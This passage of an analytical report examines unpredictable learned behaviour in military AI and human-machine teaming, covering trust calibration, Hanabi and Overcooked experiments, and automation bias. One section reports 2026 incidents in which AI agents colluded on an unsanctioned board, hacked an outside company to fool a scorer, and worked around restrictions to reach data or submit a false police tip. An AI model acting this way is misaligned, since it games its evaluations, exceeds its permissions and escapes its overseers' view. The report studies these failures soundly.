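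If escalation comes from the model, perhaps because people write more about wars than about crises that ended without fighting, a military could train out the tendency or choose a model less prone to escalate. If it comes from the interaction between models, two models with little tendency to escalate might still do so together, just as two reasonable pricing rules did, and testing each model alone would miss the problem.

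### Updates and continued learning

A machine can also acquire new behaviour after people have got used to the old. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon found that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company explained that it had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. Together, the changes seemed to have weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

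Changes to a learned model spread like this because its behaviours share parameters. Suppose *f*(*x*) is the model's output for an input *x*, and an update moves the parameters by a small amount Δ. The output then changes by roughly

∇*f*(*x*) · Δ

which means taking each parameter, multiplying how far it moved by how strongly it affects this output, and adding up the results. The developers choose Δ to improve the outputs they are looking at. Nothing makes the sum zero for all the other inputs, and they cannot check them all.

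In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of writing code with security holes without warning the user. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as intended, but it also gave malicious or disturbing answers to about 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to code, some of them about humans and AI. If an intelligence service retrained an analysis tool on one narrow task, and tests showed that it had improved at that task, the service would have no particular reason to look for changes in its other behaviour before returning it to the analysts.

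When a system keeps learning after release, no developer chooses how its behaviour changes. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and let it learn from conversations. Users taught it to post racist abuse, and Microsoft took it down within a day. An enemy army would have more reason than Tay's users did to mislead a surveillance drone that keeps learning in the field. It could drive harmless lorries past the drone for a month, until the drone learned not to report such lorries, and then load them with ammunition.

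Freezing the model stops it from learning during use, but updates can still introduce behaviour nobody specified. The US Air Force wants to be able to update its new combat drones quickly.

### Agents that keep going

Several of these mechanisms can operate together in agents built on language models, as they did on a large scale in the summer of 2026. This is possible because the agents are trained on scores, work from loose instructions and may run for hours without a person reading what they do.

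On 8 July OpenAI started a series of runs on a hacking test called ExploitGym, with tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to break into a practice program and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible because of an oversight. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research.

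OpenAI had meant each agent to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data, even though they had recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope for their tasks. OpenAI was unaware of this as it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

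Hundreds of agents broke into another company, mostly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This is another case of reward hacking. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the inquiry that the agents had found a cheat that worked for every task within about four hours. They kept going because they had concluded, from a published paper about the test, that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built that check, so the cheat would have worked without the break-in.

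The agents also did things as a group that none could have done alone. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some gave up their own chance of passing to test how the scorer would react and report back to the others. A developer who looked only at the score for each separate task probably would not have predicted this behaviour.

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices and so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to "often-unreliable" AI agents. Their remit covered the events of July but not the earlier training. That is a serious gap in tracing where the behaviour came from, because OpenAI has said that its agents were already using unsanctioned message boards in training in May. The inquiry did find that most of the activity came from a single internal model, which OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and roughly 5 percent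 came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's cases from the same year are smaller and more mundane, which makes them a better guide to everyday work. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting round a restriction to reach protected data, and evading the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal.

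Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) recounts how Claude Haiku 4.5, assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, used a form on a police website to tell the Philadelphia police that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but the instructions did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and did not set out to mislead anyone.

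In another case, Claude Mythos 5 was helping a researcher with a statistics project and queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. Anthropic puts most of the cases under "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Better instructions would probably have prevented the police tip, but they would do less to prevent persistence, because a persistent agent treats a restriction as one more obstacle. Developers also have good commercial reasons to train agents that do not give up easily.

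Persistence does not appear in every run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which the British government's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

Nearly all the more serious incidents happened in hacking exercises, with the models' usual cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic says of its own four incidents that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is fair, but a military cyber command's ordinary use would be much like the exercises, because it would be telling its agents to carry out cyberattacks and would presumably want those safeguards off as well.

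### Ordinary software surprises its makers too

Unexpected behaviour in software may not seem new. Programmers have always been surprised by their own programs, and conventional military software has killed people. Each of the Amazon pricing rules was a single line of arithmetic. These cases raise the question of why learned behaviour should be treated as a separate problem.

Consider one of the worst cases. On 25 February 1991 an American Patriot battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an incoming Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second. A tenth has no exact form in binary, so each tick was off by about 0.000000095 seconds. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, and by then the error came to

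3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

in which a Scud travels more than half a kilometre. The radar was looking in the wrong part of the sky.

Nobody had specified that behaviour, and nobody at the battery foresaw it. But once engineers knew where to look, they could trace the failure to one piece of arithmetic and show that it would produce exactly this error. Changing that arithmetic fixed it, and the corrected software reached Dhahran the next day, too late to prevent the failure. Because the error grows in proportion to running time, anyone could also calculate how many hours were safe, and a crew that restarted the computer often enough would have been protected even without the fix.

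Each of Anthropic's hacking incidents involved an ordinary fault and a learned one. The ordinary fault was a configuration error that connected the exercise to the internet, and people could find, explain and fix it. The learned fault was the models' willingness to attack what they found once connected.

Anthropic had much less success tracing the learned fault. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library that programmers worldwide install code from, and 15 outside systems installed it. In July Anthropic attributed this mainly to the configuration error, because the model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the internet was a simulation. It changed its mind by September, after rerunning the model from points within the incident with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model mostly carried on, and only unambiguous proof stopped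 it. Anthropic now says it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It searched the model's training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

Early reports of the Hugging Face attack also needed correcting. They said that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers, but the independent inquiry later found that they were mainly studying the scorer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's call for companies to examine the "motives" behind such incidents and how training and deployment produced them. Investigators traced the Patriot's failure to a line of code, but a similar inquiry into a trained model may produce only a plausible explanation.

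Even finding all the instances of a learned fault is laborious. Every Patriot with the same software had the same clock error, and an engineer could confirm that from the code. Anthropic found its first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 records of its models' activity, but that scan missed a fourth. After finding it, the company widened the search to about 481 million records and had AI review 9.2 million of them, which turned up no others as serious. A learned fault can also be hard to reproduce. If an agent misbehaves in one run out of five, five repeat runs will all go well about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and an investigator could easily conclude that nothing is wrong.

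Developers try to correct a model's unwanted behaviour with more training, which may make it less frequent without eliminating it. A partial fix like this would have been unacceptable for the Patriot's clock error. In a simulated replication of a hacking exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer Claude models. Anthropic has some evidence that extra alignment training accounts for part of this improvement, but it is unsure how far results from a simulation carry over to real systems.

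Much of the objection still holds. Large conventional programs can be nearly as hard to understand as trained ones, especially when several interact. Learned systems also have one advantage for investigators, who can restart a saved model from the middle of an incident, change one piece of evidence and see what it does, as Anthropic did. They can't do that with a soldier or the staff of a headquarters. Developers can also put ordinary, checkable limits around a learned system.

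Isolating a model from outside networks is the best answer to the whole problem, where it is possible, because it limits the damage whatever the model has learned. Nobody has a formula for when a trained model will misbehave, as there was for the error in the Patriot's clock, and Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed anything this serious. The company believes that its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been properly cut off from the internet, and it is surely right. An army can isolate an agent that plans convoys or reads satellite images, but not one that it sends into an enemy's network, because that agent has to be connected to the systems it attacks.

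## How teams work with a partner they cannot anticipate

Human teams cope with surprises partly because their members know a good deal about one another. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) lists four requirements for joint work. Team members must agree to work together and keep renewing that agreement. They must be able to predict one another, and to redirect one another when conditions change. They must also maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share.

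All of this takes effort even without machines. In an Army exercise that the researchers watched, an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called the man to check.

People learn to predict their colleagues by working with them for a long time. Where staff turn over quickly, organisations rely on written procedures, so a newcomer knows what a stranger in the next post will do. Both methods work less well with a learning system, because procedures do not cover behaviour that nobody specified and an update can make months of shared experience out of date. People also predict one another by asking what they would do in the other's place, but Klein and colleagues warn that this usually fails with machines.

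Automation was hard to anticipate long before learning systems arrived. Airline pilots have often wondered what their flight computers were doing, why, and what they would do next. If ice builds up on one wing, the automation may correct for the uneven lift without alerting the crew until it is near its limit. The crew may then take over too late, or unprepared. Klein and colleagues also point out that making a machine more adaptable can make it less predictable. Operators who see a system adjusting to their habits may become reluctant to adjust to it.

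### Mental models and updates

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a game that shows how people form a mental model of a machine and what happens when the machine changes. Workers hired online judged whether each of 150 box-like objects was defective, with the help of a program called Marvin that labelled each one. A worker who accepted a correct label earned 4 cents, and one who accepted a wrong label lost 16. Workers could instead have the right answer computed, but then they earned nothing. The true labels were random, so workers could not get better at judging the objects and could only learn when to doubt Marvin.

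Marvin labelled objects correctly 80 percent of the time, and its errors followed a simple pattern. For example, it might be wrong about every blue square. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, so accepting every label earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). A worker who had spotted the pattern could accept every label except those for blue squares and earn an average of 3.2 cents per object (0.8 × 4).

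Halfway through, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 percent. For some workers, the new errors all fell within the old pattern (only small blue squares, for example), and these workers' scores improved. For others, Marvin's errors were now on objects it had previously got right. Until these workers learned the new pattern, they did worse than they would have done with the old, less accurate Marvin.

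The payments show why. Suppose that all of the new errors fall outside the old pattern and the worker has not noticed. She still pays to check the blue squares, which Marvin now gets right, and accepts the other 80 percent of labels, including all the wrong ones. Her average earnings fall to

0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents

per object, although Marvin has become more accurate. (This is a worst case, not the score that the workers actually got.)

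The workers' task was easier than a real operator's. Marvin's errors depended on two or three features, whereas a real system's errors may depend on things its operator cannot see, so they will look random to her. Workers also learned at once whether each decision had been right. An intelligence analyst who passes on a wrongly identified target may never find out, so her mental model can stay wrong for years. A mental model built from experience also cannot include unspecified behaviour that first appears in combat.

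Bansal and colleagues also propose scoring an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They trained pairs of programs to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, using 200 examples for the old version and 5,000 for the new. The new versions performed better overall, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score was for a program predicting hospital deaths, where the new version got 60 percent of the cases wrong that the old one had got right.

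Developers can reduce this problem by adding a penalty during training for errors on cases that the old version handled correctly. A small penalty improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, while a large one reduced accuracy more. An air force buying updates for its drones could therefore ask for the compatibility score along with the accuracy. Pilots would still need to know in which cases the update still introduced new errors.

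### Partners that trained with copies of themselves

Bansal's workers only had to accept or reject advice. Coordination is harder when both partners act at once, as in the video game Overcooked, where two cooks share a cramped kitchen, put onions in pots, wait for the soup and deliver it on plates. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used a simplified version of the game in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* to test agents that had learned through self-play, the method that produced the hide-and-seek tactics.

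Self-play works well for competitive games because an opponent's mistakes help the agent. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games. In the competitive one, the agent makes the move that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 if its opponent blunders. In the cooperative one, it makes the move that would earn 8 points with a perfect partner, but it gets only 1 if its partner blunders. Similarly, a dogfighting program benefits from an enemy pilot's mistakes, but an uncrewed wingman has to cope with the mistakes of the pilot it flies with.

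The researchers recruited 60 people online and gave each one of three kinds of agent. One kind had trained against itself, another with a varied population of agents, and the third with a rough imitation of human play that the researchers had built from about 16 recorded games per kitchen. The third kind did significantly better with people than either of the others. It was ahead in three of the five kitchens and about level with the better alternative in the remaining two.

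The self-play agents failed in specific ways. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, so an agent would wait for soup from that pot while its human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen they usually adapted to traffic in only one direction, and when people moved in the opposite direction, the agents kept colliding with them until the people gave way. This one-way system emerged in training, without anyone specifying it, because both cooks were the same program, and it failed when a person replaced one of them.

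Agents trained with imitations of people had a smaller advantage when paired with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people adapt. Players worked out which route an agent kept taking and stayed clear of it. This made up for some of the agent's rigidity, but the human did all the adjusting, which may be harder for a pilot who is also flying a jet.

Later work suggests that better training can fix much of this. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an agent that learned to work with many different conventions, such as both directions of traffic around a ring-shaped kitchen. In that kitchen, people scored slightly more with the agent than with an expert human partner. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people each played with six kinds of agent, and agents trained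 with a new method coordinated better with unfamiliar partners than those trained with earlier methods. Learned partners therefore do not inherently coordinate poorly. But these agents were trained on soup-making tasks with a handful of possible moves, where a designer can cover the likely conventions far more easily than in air combat.

### A learned partner that people disliked

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see each other's cards but not their own. They build five coloured piles in order, for a maximum of 25 points, and can communicate only through a limited number of hints about colours and numbers. A good player considers why a partner gave a particular hint, which makes the game a simple test of common ground.

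In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play three games of Hanabi with a rule-based program and three with a learned one, without telling them which was which. The learned program, Other-Play, had been the best available at playing with unfamiliar partners. Its designers had tried to stop it from developing private conventions, but some versions still did, for example by using a colour hint to mean "discard your fifth card".

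Scores did not differ significantly between the two partners, but people clearly preferred the rule-based one, and they trusted and understood it more. One player complained about the learned partner, "I gave him information and he just throws it away", and some players stopped trying to cooperate with it. Three players reached 24 points in a game with the learned partner, one short of perfect, yet all three strongly preferred the rule-based one. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with the learned partner and only 35 with the rule-based one.

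In the ratings after each game, novices judged the two programs about equally, but experienced players rated the learned program much lower. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* therefore overstates the result when it reports that people "consistently hated" playing with the learned program. The experienced players had the most elaborate expectations of what a hint should mean, so they had the most to lose from a partner that did not share them. This matters for armed forces because the first users of a new system are often their most experienced people.

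In a larger experiment, reported in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), 241 people, most of them from a university's volunteer pool, each played with two of eight programs. This time the two programs from 2021 got about the same ratings. Some of the highest ratings went to programs that had learned by another method, called off-belief learning. The simplest of these acts only on what the cards and hints reveal and does not rely on conventions. People had apparently objected to the older learned program's particular habits rather than to learning itself.

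The team's score only weakly predicted how people rated a partner. Excluding a program that played at random, the correlation was 0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Visible blunders seemed to matter more. Players could press a button whenever a partner's move looked questionable. In 43 percent of the cases where they pressed it after the program played a card, the program should have known the card was unplayable.

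Players gave somewhat higher ratings to programs with more varied actions, so they could evidently accept variety if the moves made sense to them. The researchers caution that people might prefer less variety on a factory line, and the same is probably true when a drone flies close to a crewed aircraft. They also warn that a brilliant move can look like a blunder at the time. A drone wingman that makes such a move may gain an advantage but lose its pilot's cooperation.

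### The machine as a teammate

These experiments help in judging three views of the relation between people and learning systems. The most ambitious treats the machine as a teammate that should meet the same requirements as a person. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2004 list, described robots that would function less like tools and more like teammates.

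The model is useful as a list of things to build. The Overcooked agents improved when their designers took the partner into account, and the better-liked Hanabi programs were easier to understand. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) turns the theory behind the list into questionnaires. Respondents judge, for example, whether a partner makes its intentions visible, knows its own limits and responds to guidance. In three studies with 409 people, the questionnaires distinguished better partners from worse ones. However, they measure how cooperative a partner seems, and the Hanabi scores show that this can differ from how well the team performs.

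Present systems fall short of the model. Klein and colleagues wrote in 2004 that no machine could fully enter into the kind of agreement that people make with one another, and imagined that future machines might be teammates only in the way a young child or a novice can be. Language-model agents can now discuss a plan and report on their progress, which was far beyond the machines of 2004. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had recognised that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway. Such a partner is hard to redirect, even if it can describe its intentions.

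Even the belief that a teammate is a machine may harm a team's performance. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), some teams worked with a supposed AI that a human expert secretly controlled. Teams that knew all their members were human performed better overall, although not significantly so on easy tasks, and improved more with practice. The expert may have acted or communicated differently while pretending to be a machine, so the result does not prove that belief alone was responsible. Still, it suggests that a team could perform worse with a machine than with an equally skilled human.

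### The machine as a tool

In the second model, the machine produces an output and a person decides what to do with it. Targeting support software mostly works this way. There is much more evidence on this model than on machines as teammates, and the results are mixed.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The review reports each result as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary.

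On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23). An organisation that cared only about the measured performance should therefore, on average, have let the better of the two work alone.

The average hides a large difference. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI alone was better, adding a person made the result worse (*g* = −0.54). The review illustrates this with an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks:

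| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. This is a problem for the tool model, because armies are most eager to buy a tool for tasks it does better than their staff. On those tasks the operator is least able to correct it, and she may be no better than anyone else at telling when its training has gone wrong.

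Language models have not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments measured the AI alone. People checked the agents' work on only 30 papers for each stage. However, the findings closely match those of the earlier review, which people compiled by hand, so the main result is unlikely to come from the automation.

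Neither review settles what an army should do. Both measure performance on the task, and an army may keep a person involved in the decision for legal or moral reasons even if this reduces accuracy. The 2024 review also leaves out tasks that neither a person nor a machine could do alone, which may include some of the most useful military ones. The results varied greatly between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular targeting system.

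Dividing the work in advance may help. In most of the decision experiments in the 2024 review, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three experiments gave each side its own part of the task, and their results were slightly positive but far from conclusive. In the 2026 analysis, some division of labour was correlated with better team results, relative both to people alone and to the better of the person or the AI alone. Researchers may have tended to divide tasks that were easy to divide, but the correlation fits what the other experiments found. A person who is responsible for a separate part of the work does not have to guess, case by case, whether the machine has got its own part wrong.

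### The machine as an animal with a handler

Armies have long worked with dogs, which are capable, trained partners that nobody fully understands. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes modeling human-machine teams on soldiers and their dogs, and calling the person a "handler" instead of a user. Wood rejects comparing the machine to a child soldier, because that assumes more unpredictability than any system fit for use would have and raises separate moral problems. Wood also rejects comparing the team to a centaur, half human and half horse, because that hides the fact that the machine may act against the human's wishes.

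Wood argues that a handler mainly needs familiarity with the machine. A dog's owner cannot explain how the animal's brain works, but can often sense when it is about to misbehave. A tank commander may likewise sense that something is wrong with a vehicle before any instrument shows it. Wood would therefore involve handlers while the machine is still in training. They would see the data and the mistakes, and try to trick or break the system to find its limits. They would also accompany it on operations, decide when to "take off the leash", and help the technicians when something went wrong.

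The proposal is attractive because it assumes the machine will sometimes surprise people and gives someone the job of learning how. It would also have helped Bansal's workers, who had to discover Marvin's errors at their own expense. Handlers who had searched for those errors in training would have started with a much better mental model.

Wood also identifies limits to the comparison between dogs and machines. A failure can spread across a whole force through networked machines, whereas one dog's mistake affects only that dog. Handlers have to watch for different signs, because machines go wrong through bad data, programming errors or enemy interference rather than fear or excitement. A machine's mistake may also be a sign of a wider fault, while a dog's is usually specific to the moment. Dogs can be sincere with their handlers, and it is unclear how a machine could be.

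Soldiers' attachment to their machines is another problem. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who brought in a damaged robot, in tears, and asked whether the repair shop could put "Scooby-Doo" back together. Another ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot, even though armies buy such machines partly to spare soldiers these risks. Wood suggests pairing the handler with the software and treating the vehicle as replaceable, but this could move the attachment to the software.

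Wood offers no experiment to support the argument for familiarity, which is weaker than it first appears. Wood concedes in a footnote that an owner's trust in a pet does not directly produce good predictions, which also require some technical knowledge. A handler who is confident but wrong about how a machine will behave might be more dangerous than a cautious stranger. People have also learned over thousands of years to read a dog's warning signs, such as a stiff posture or a low growl, while a neural network gives no warning unless somebody builds one in.

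Updates are probably the biggest difficulty. A dog changes slowly, and its handler is there to see it. But if the U.S. Air Force switches a combat drone to another company's software, the handler suddenly loses a familiar partner. The incompatible update in Bansal's game had the same effect on a small scale. Handlers would need to take part in training each new version, and the companies would have to let them. Unlike dogs, though, copies of a frozen model are identical, so a few good handlers could teach a whole air wing.

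### Learning together

In co-learning, the machine keeps adapting to the person while the person learns about the machine. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, propose a military version in which the person and the machine give each other feedback, and the machine has more or less authority depending on conditions.

They have modelled it but not tested it with people. Their simulation follows six quantities over time: the human's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared awareness of the situation, the human's trust, the AI's authority and the human's mental workload. Simple equations connect them. For authority, the rule is

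rate of change = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

With the starting values the researchers chose, this comes to 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.18, so the AI's authority begins to rise.

The simulated team has an hour to plan a cyberattack on an air-defence network in a coastal city. The attack might also cut off hospital data links, so the team has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate to the military advantage. For about half an hour, the human and AI sides of the team both learn, and the balance stays slightly favourable. Then trust collapses because of the high uncertainty, the AI loses its authority, and the balance turns negative. It is favourable for only 44 percent of the hour, so the team would have to delay, replan or abandon the attack.

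Maathuis and Cools wrote the AI's loss of authority under uncertainty into the model's equations, so the simulation could hardly have shown anything else. They take the result as a sign that the model works, because military doctrine would require the same behaviour. The 44 percent figure is also hard to interpret, because military advantage in the model depends partly on how much authority the AI has. Taking authority away from the AI therefore makes the attack itself look less worthwhile, even though a real air-defence network is worth the same to an attacker whoever does the planning.

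Maathuis and Cools describe an earlier experiment by van den Bosch and colleagues that comes closest to a test with people. It paired a human with a robot in a simulated search and rescue. Structured exercises in learning together improved people's understanding of their robot partner but did not necessarily improve the team's performance. Better understanding may not help much if the partner still cannot do its share of the job, or if people cannot act on what they have learned.

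Co-learning also raises a problem that Klein and colleagues described in 2004: a machine that adapts continuously may change too often for its partner to form a reliable mental model. The Overcooked players succeeded partly because the agents they were adjusting to stayed the same. One compromise would be to let people learn all the time but change the machine only at announced intervals, with practice before it returns to service. In Bansal's game, the workers' performance recovered once they had learned the new pattern of errors, but they could learn it by trial and error because each mistake cost them only 16 cents.

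## Trust in a system that changes or surprises

When mistakes have serious consequences, an operator has to decide how far to trust a machine before she has finished learning about it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does. An operator may trust a targeting aid but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it and follow it anyway because she has no better option. Trustworthiness is how well the machine can actually do the job.

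Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the machine is in the case at hand. Too much trust tends to lead to overuse, which Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called misuse in 1997, and too little leads to disuse. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the ship's automated navigation malfunctioned, and it drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and gave up the potential benefits.

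Trust can match a machine's average performance and still be wrong most of the time. Suppose an analyst trusts a program equally in sunshine and in fog, although it performs much worse in fog. Lee and See would say that her trust has poor resolution, because it barely responds to large changes in what the program can do. Poor resolution is especially dangerous with a machine that changes.

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a stricter condition, that the machine's trustworthiness must cause the trust. A pilot who by nature trusts every machine a fair amount will sometimes be right by luck, but his trust will not fall when an update makes the machine worse. Much of people's trust seems to have other causes. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) cites a survey in which 70 percent of respondents in China said they trusted AI, against 25 percent in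 the United States. Those answers can hardly reflect the merits of any particular system.

Researchers typically test calibration by changing how good a machine is and seeing whether people rely on it more or less. This measures behaviour, which depends on workload and self-confidence as well as trust. Others use questionnaires, facial expressions or recordings of brain activity, so two experiments on "trust" may have measured different things.

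### When to check an output

*Trust Us*, a paper that compares definitions of trust, proposes that people weigh their trust against the risk they perceive before they decide to rely on something. *Trust Us* leaves the weighing general, but a simple rule makes it explicit. Leave an output unchecked when

chance of error × loss from an error < cost of checking

Suppose an error causes a loss of 1,000 and a check causes a loss of 20, in the same units. If 1 percent of outputs are wrong, the expected loss from an unchecked output is 10, which is less than 20, so the operator should rely on it. If the error rate rises to 5 percent, after an update or in new terrain, the expected loss is 50 and she should check. The two options have the same expected loss at an error rate of 2 percent (20 ÷ 1,000).

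An operator acts on the error rate she believes, but the true rate determines what she pays:

| True error rate | Rate she believes | What she does | Average cost per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | Relies | 10 |
| 1% | 5% | Checks | 20 |
| 5% | 5% | Checks | 20 |
| 5% | 1% | Relies | 50 |

With these numbers, needless checking wastes 10 per output, while misplaced reliance wastes 30.

The rule assumes that a check catches every error. If it catches only half, it prevents only half the loss, and checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 4 percent. The size of the loss matters even more. If an error could cause a loss of 1,000,000, the operator should check unless the error rate is below 0.002 percent, and she will rarely have good evidence that it is. An army may also have to check some outputs for legal reasons, even when the error rate is below the threshold.

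### Why a good record can mislead

The operator needs to know the current machine's error rate in the place where she is using it, but she usually has only a record of how an earlier version performed somewhere else.

Suppose an analyst has seen a program make 10 errors in 1,000 outputs. An update raises its error rate to 5 percent, but she simply adds the new results to the old record. The record will not reach the 2 percent threshold until she has seen about 333 more outputs:

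(10 + 0.05 × 333) ÷ (1,000 + 333) ≈ 0.02

By then, she has lost about 10,000 (333 × 30) by relying on the program instead of checking it. An analyst with ten times as much experience of the old version would take ten times as long to notice. Both calculations assume that the analyst finds out about every error, which is unlikely if she doesn't check the outputs.

She could instead start a new record after every update. A short record is weak evidence, though, since a program with a 5 percent error rate will get all of its first 20 outputs right about 36 percent of the time. If she checks the first 50, she will find at least one error about 92 percent of the time, and the checks will cost 1,000, the same as a single missed error. One error in 50 is a good reason to keep checking, but it does not prove that the program has got worse, because the old version would have made at least one about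 40 percent of the time.

An update at least tells an operator when to reassess her trust in a system. A frozen model moved from desert to city keeps the same version number but may have a very different error rate. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, discuss a related problem in mission-planning software. Some of the methods they work with assume that small changes in conditions produce small changes in results, but this assumption can abruptly fail in military operations. People make much the same assumption when they trust a machine in a new place because the place looks similar to the old one.

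The Boeing 737 Max shows what can happen when people trust a changed machine because of its predecessor's record, although its software did not learn. Boeing had moved the engines, which altered how the aircraft flew, and added software to make it handle like the older 737. This let the company sell it as an update, so pilots did not need the training required for a new aircraft. In October 2018 and again a few months later, a faulty sensor reading led the software to push an aircraft's nose down repeatedly until it crashed, killing everyone on board. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, argue that Boeing trusted the software because earlier flight-control systems had been reliable.

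The pilots had even less chance to adjust their trust, because Boeing had designed the change so that they would not feel it. Air forces face a similar temptation when they update a drone's software. Pilots will welcome a new version that handles like the old one, but they may then expect it to make the same errors.

Trust can also change the conditions in which people use a machine. Christianson and colleagues cite road-safety research in which drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front. Later work found the link between safety measures and risk-taking less clear than the early studies had suggested. A commander who trusts a drone because of its good record may send it into worse weather or more crowded streets, where its error rate is higher.

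### Automation bias in civilians and cadets

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence should outweigh it. A person may act on a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission).

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden. In most of the real rounds, they gave an answer, received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was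 right. They also varied whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

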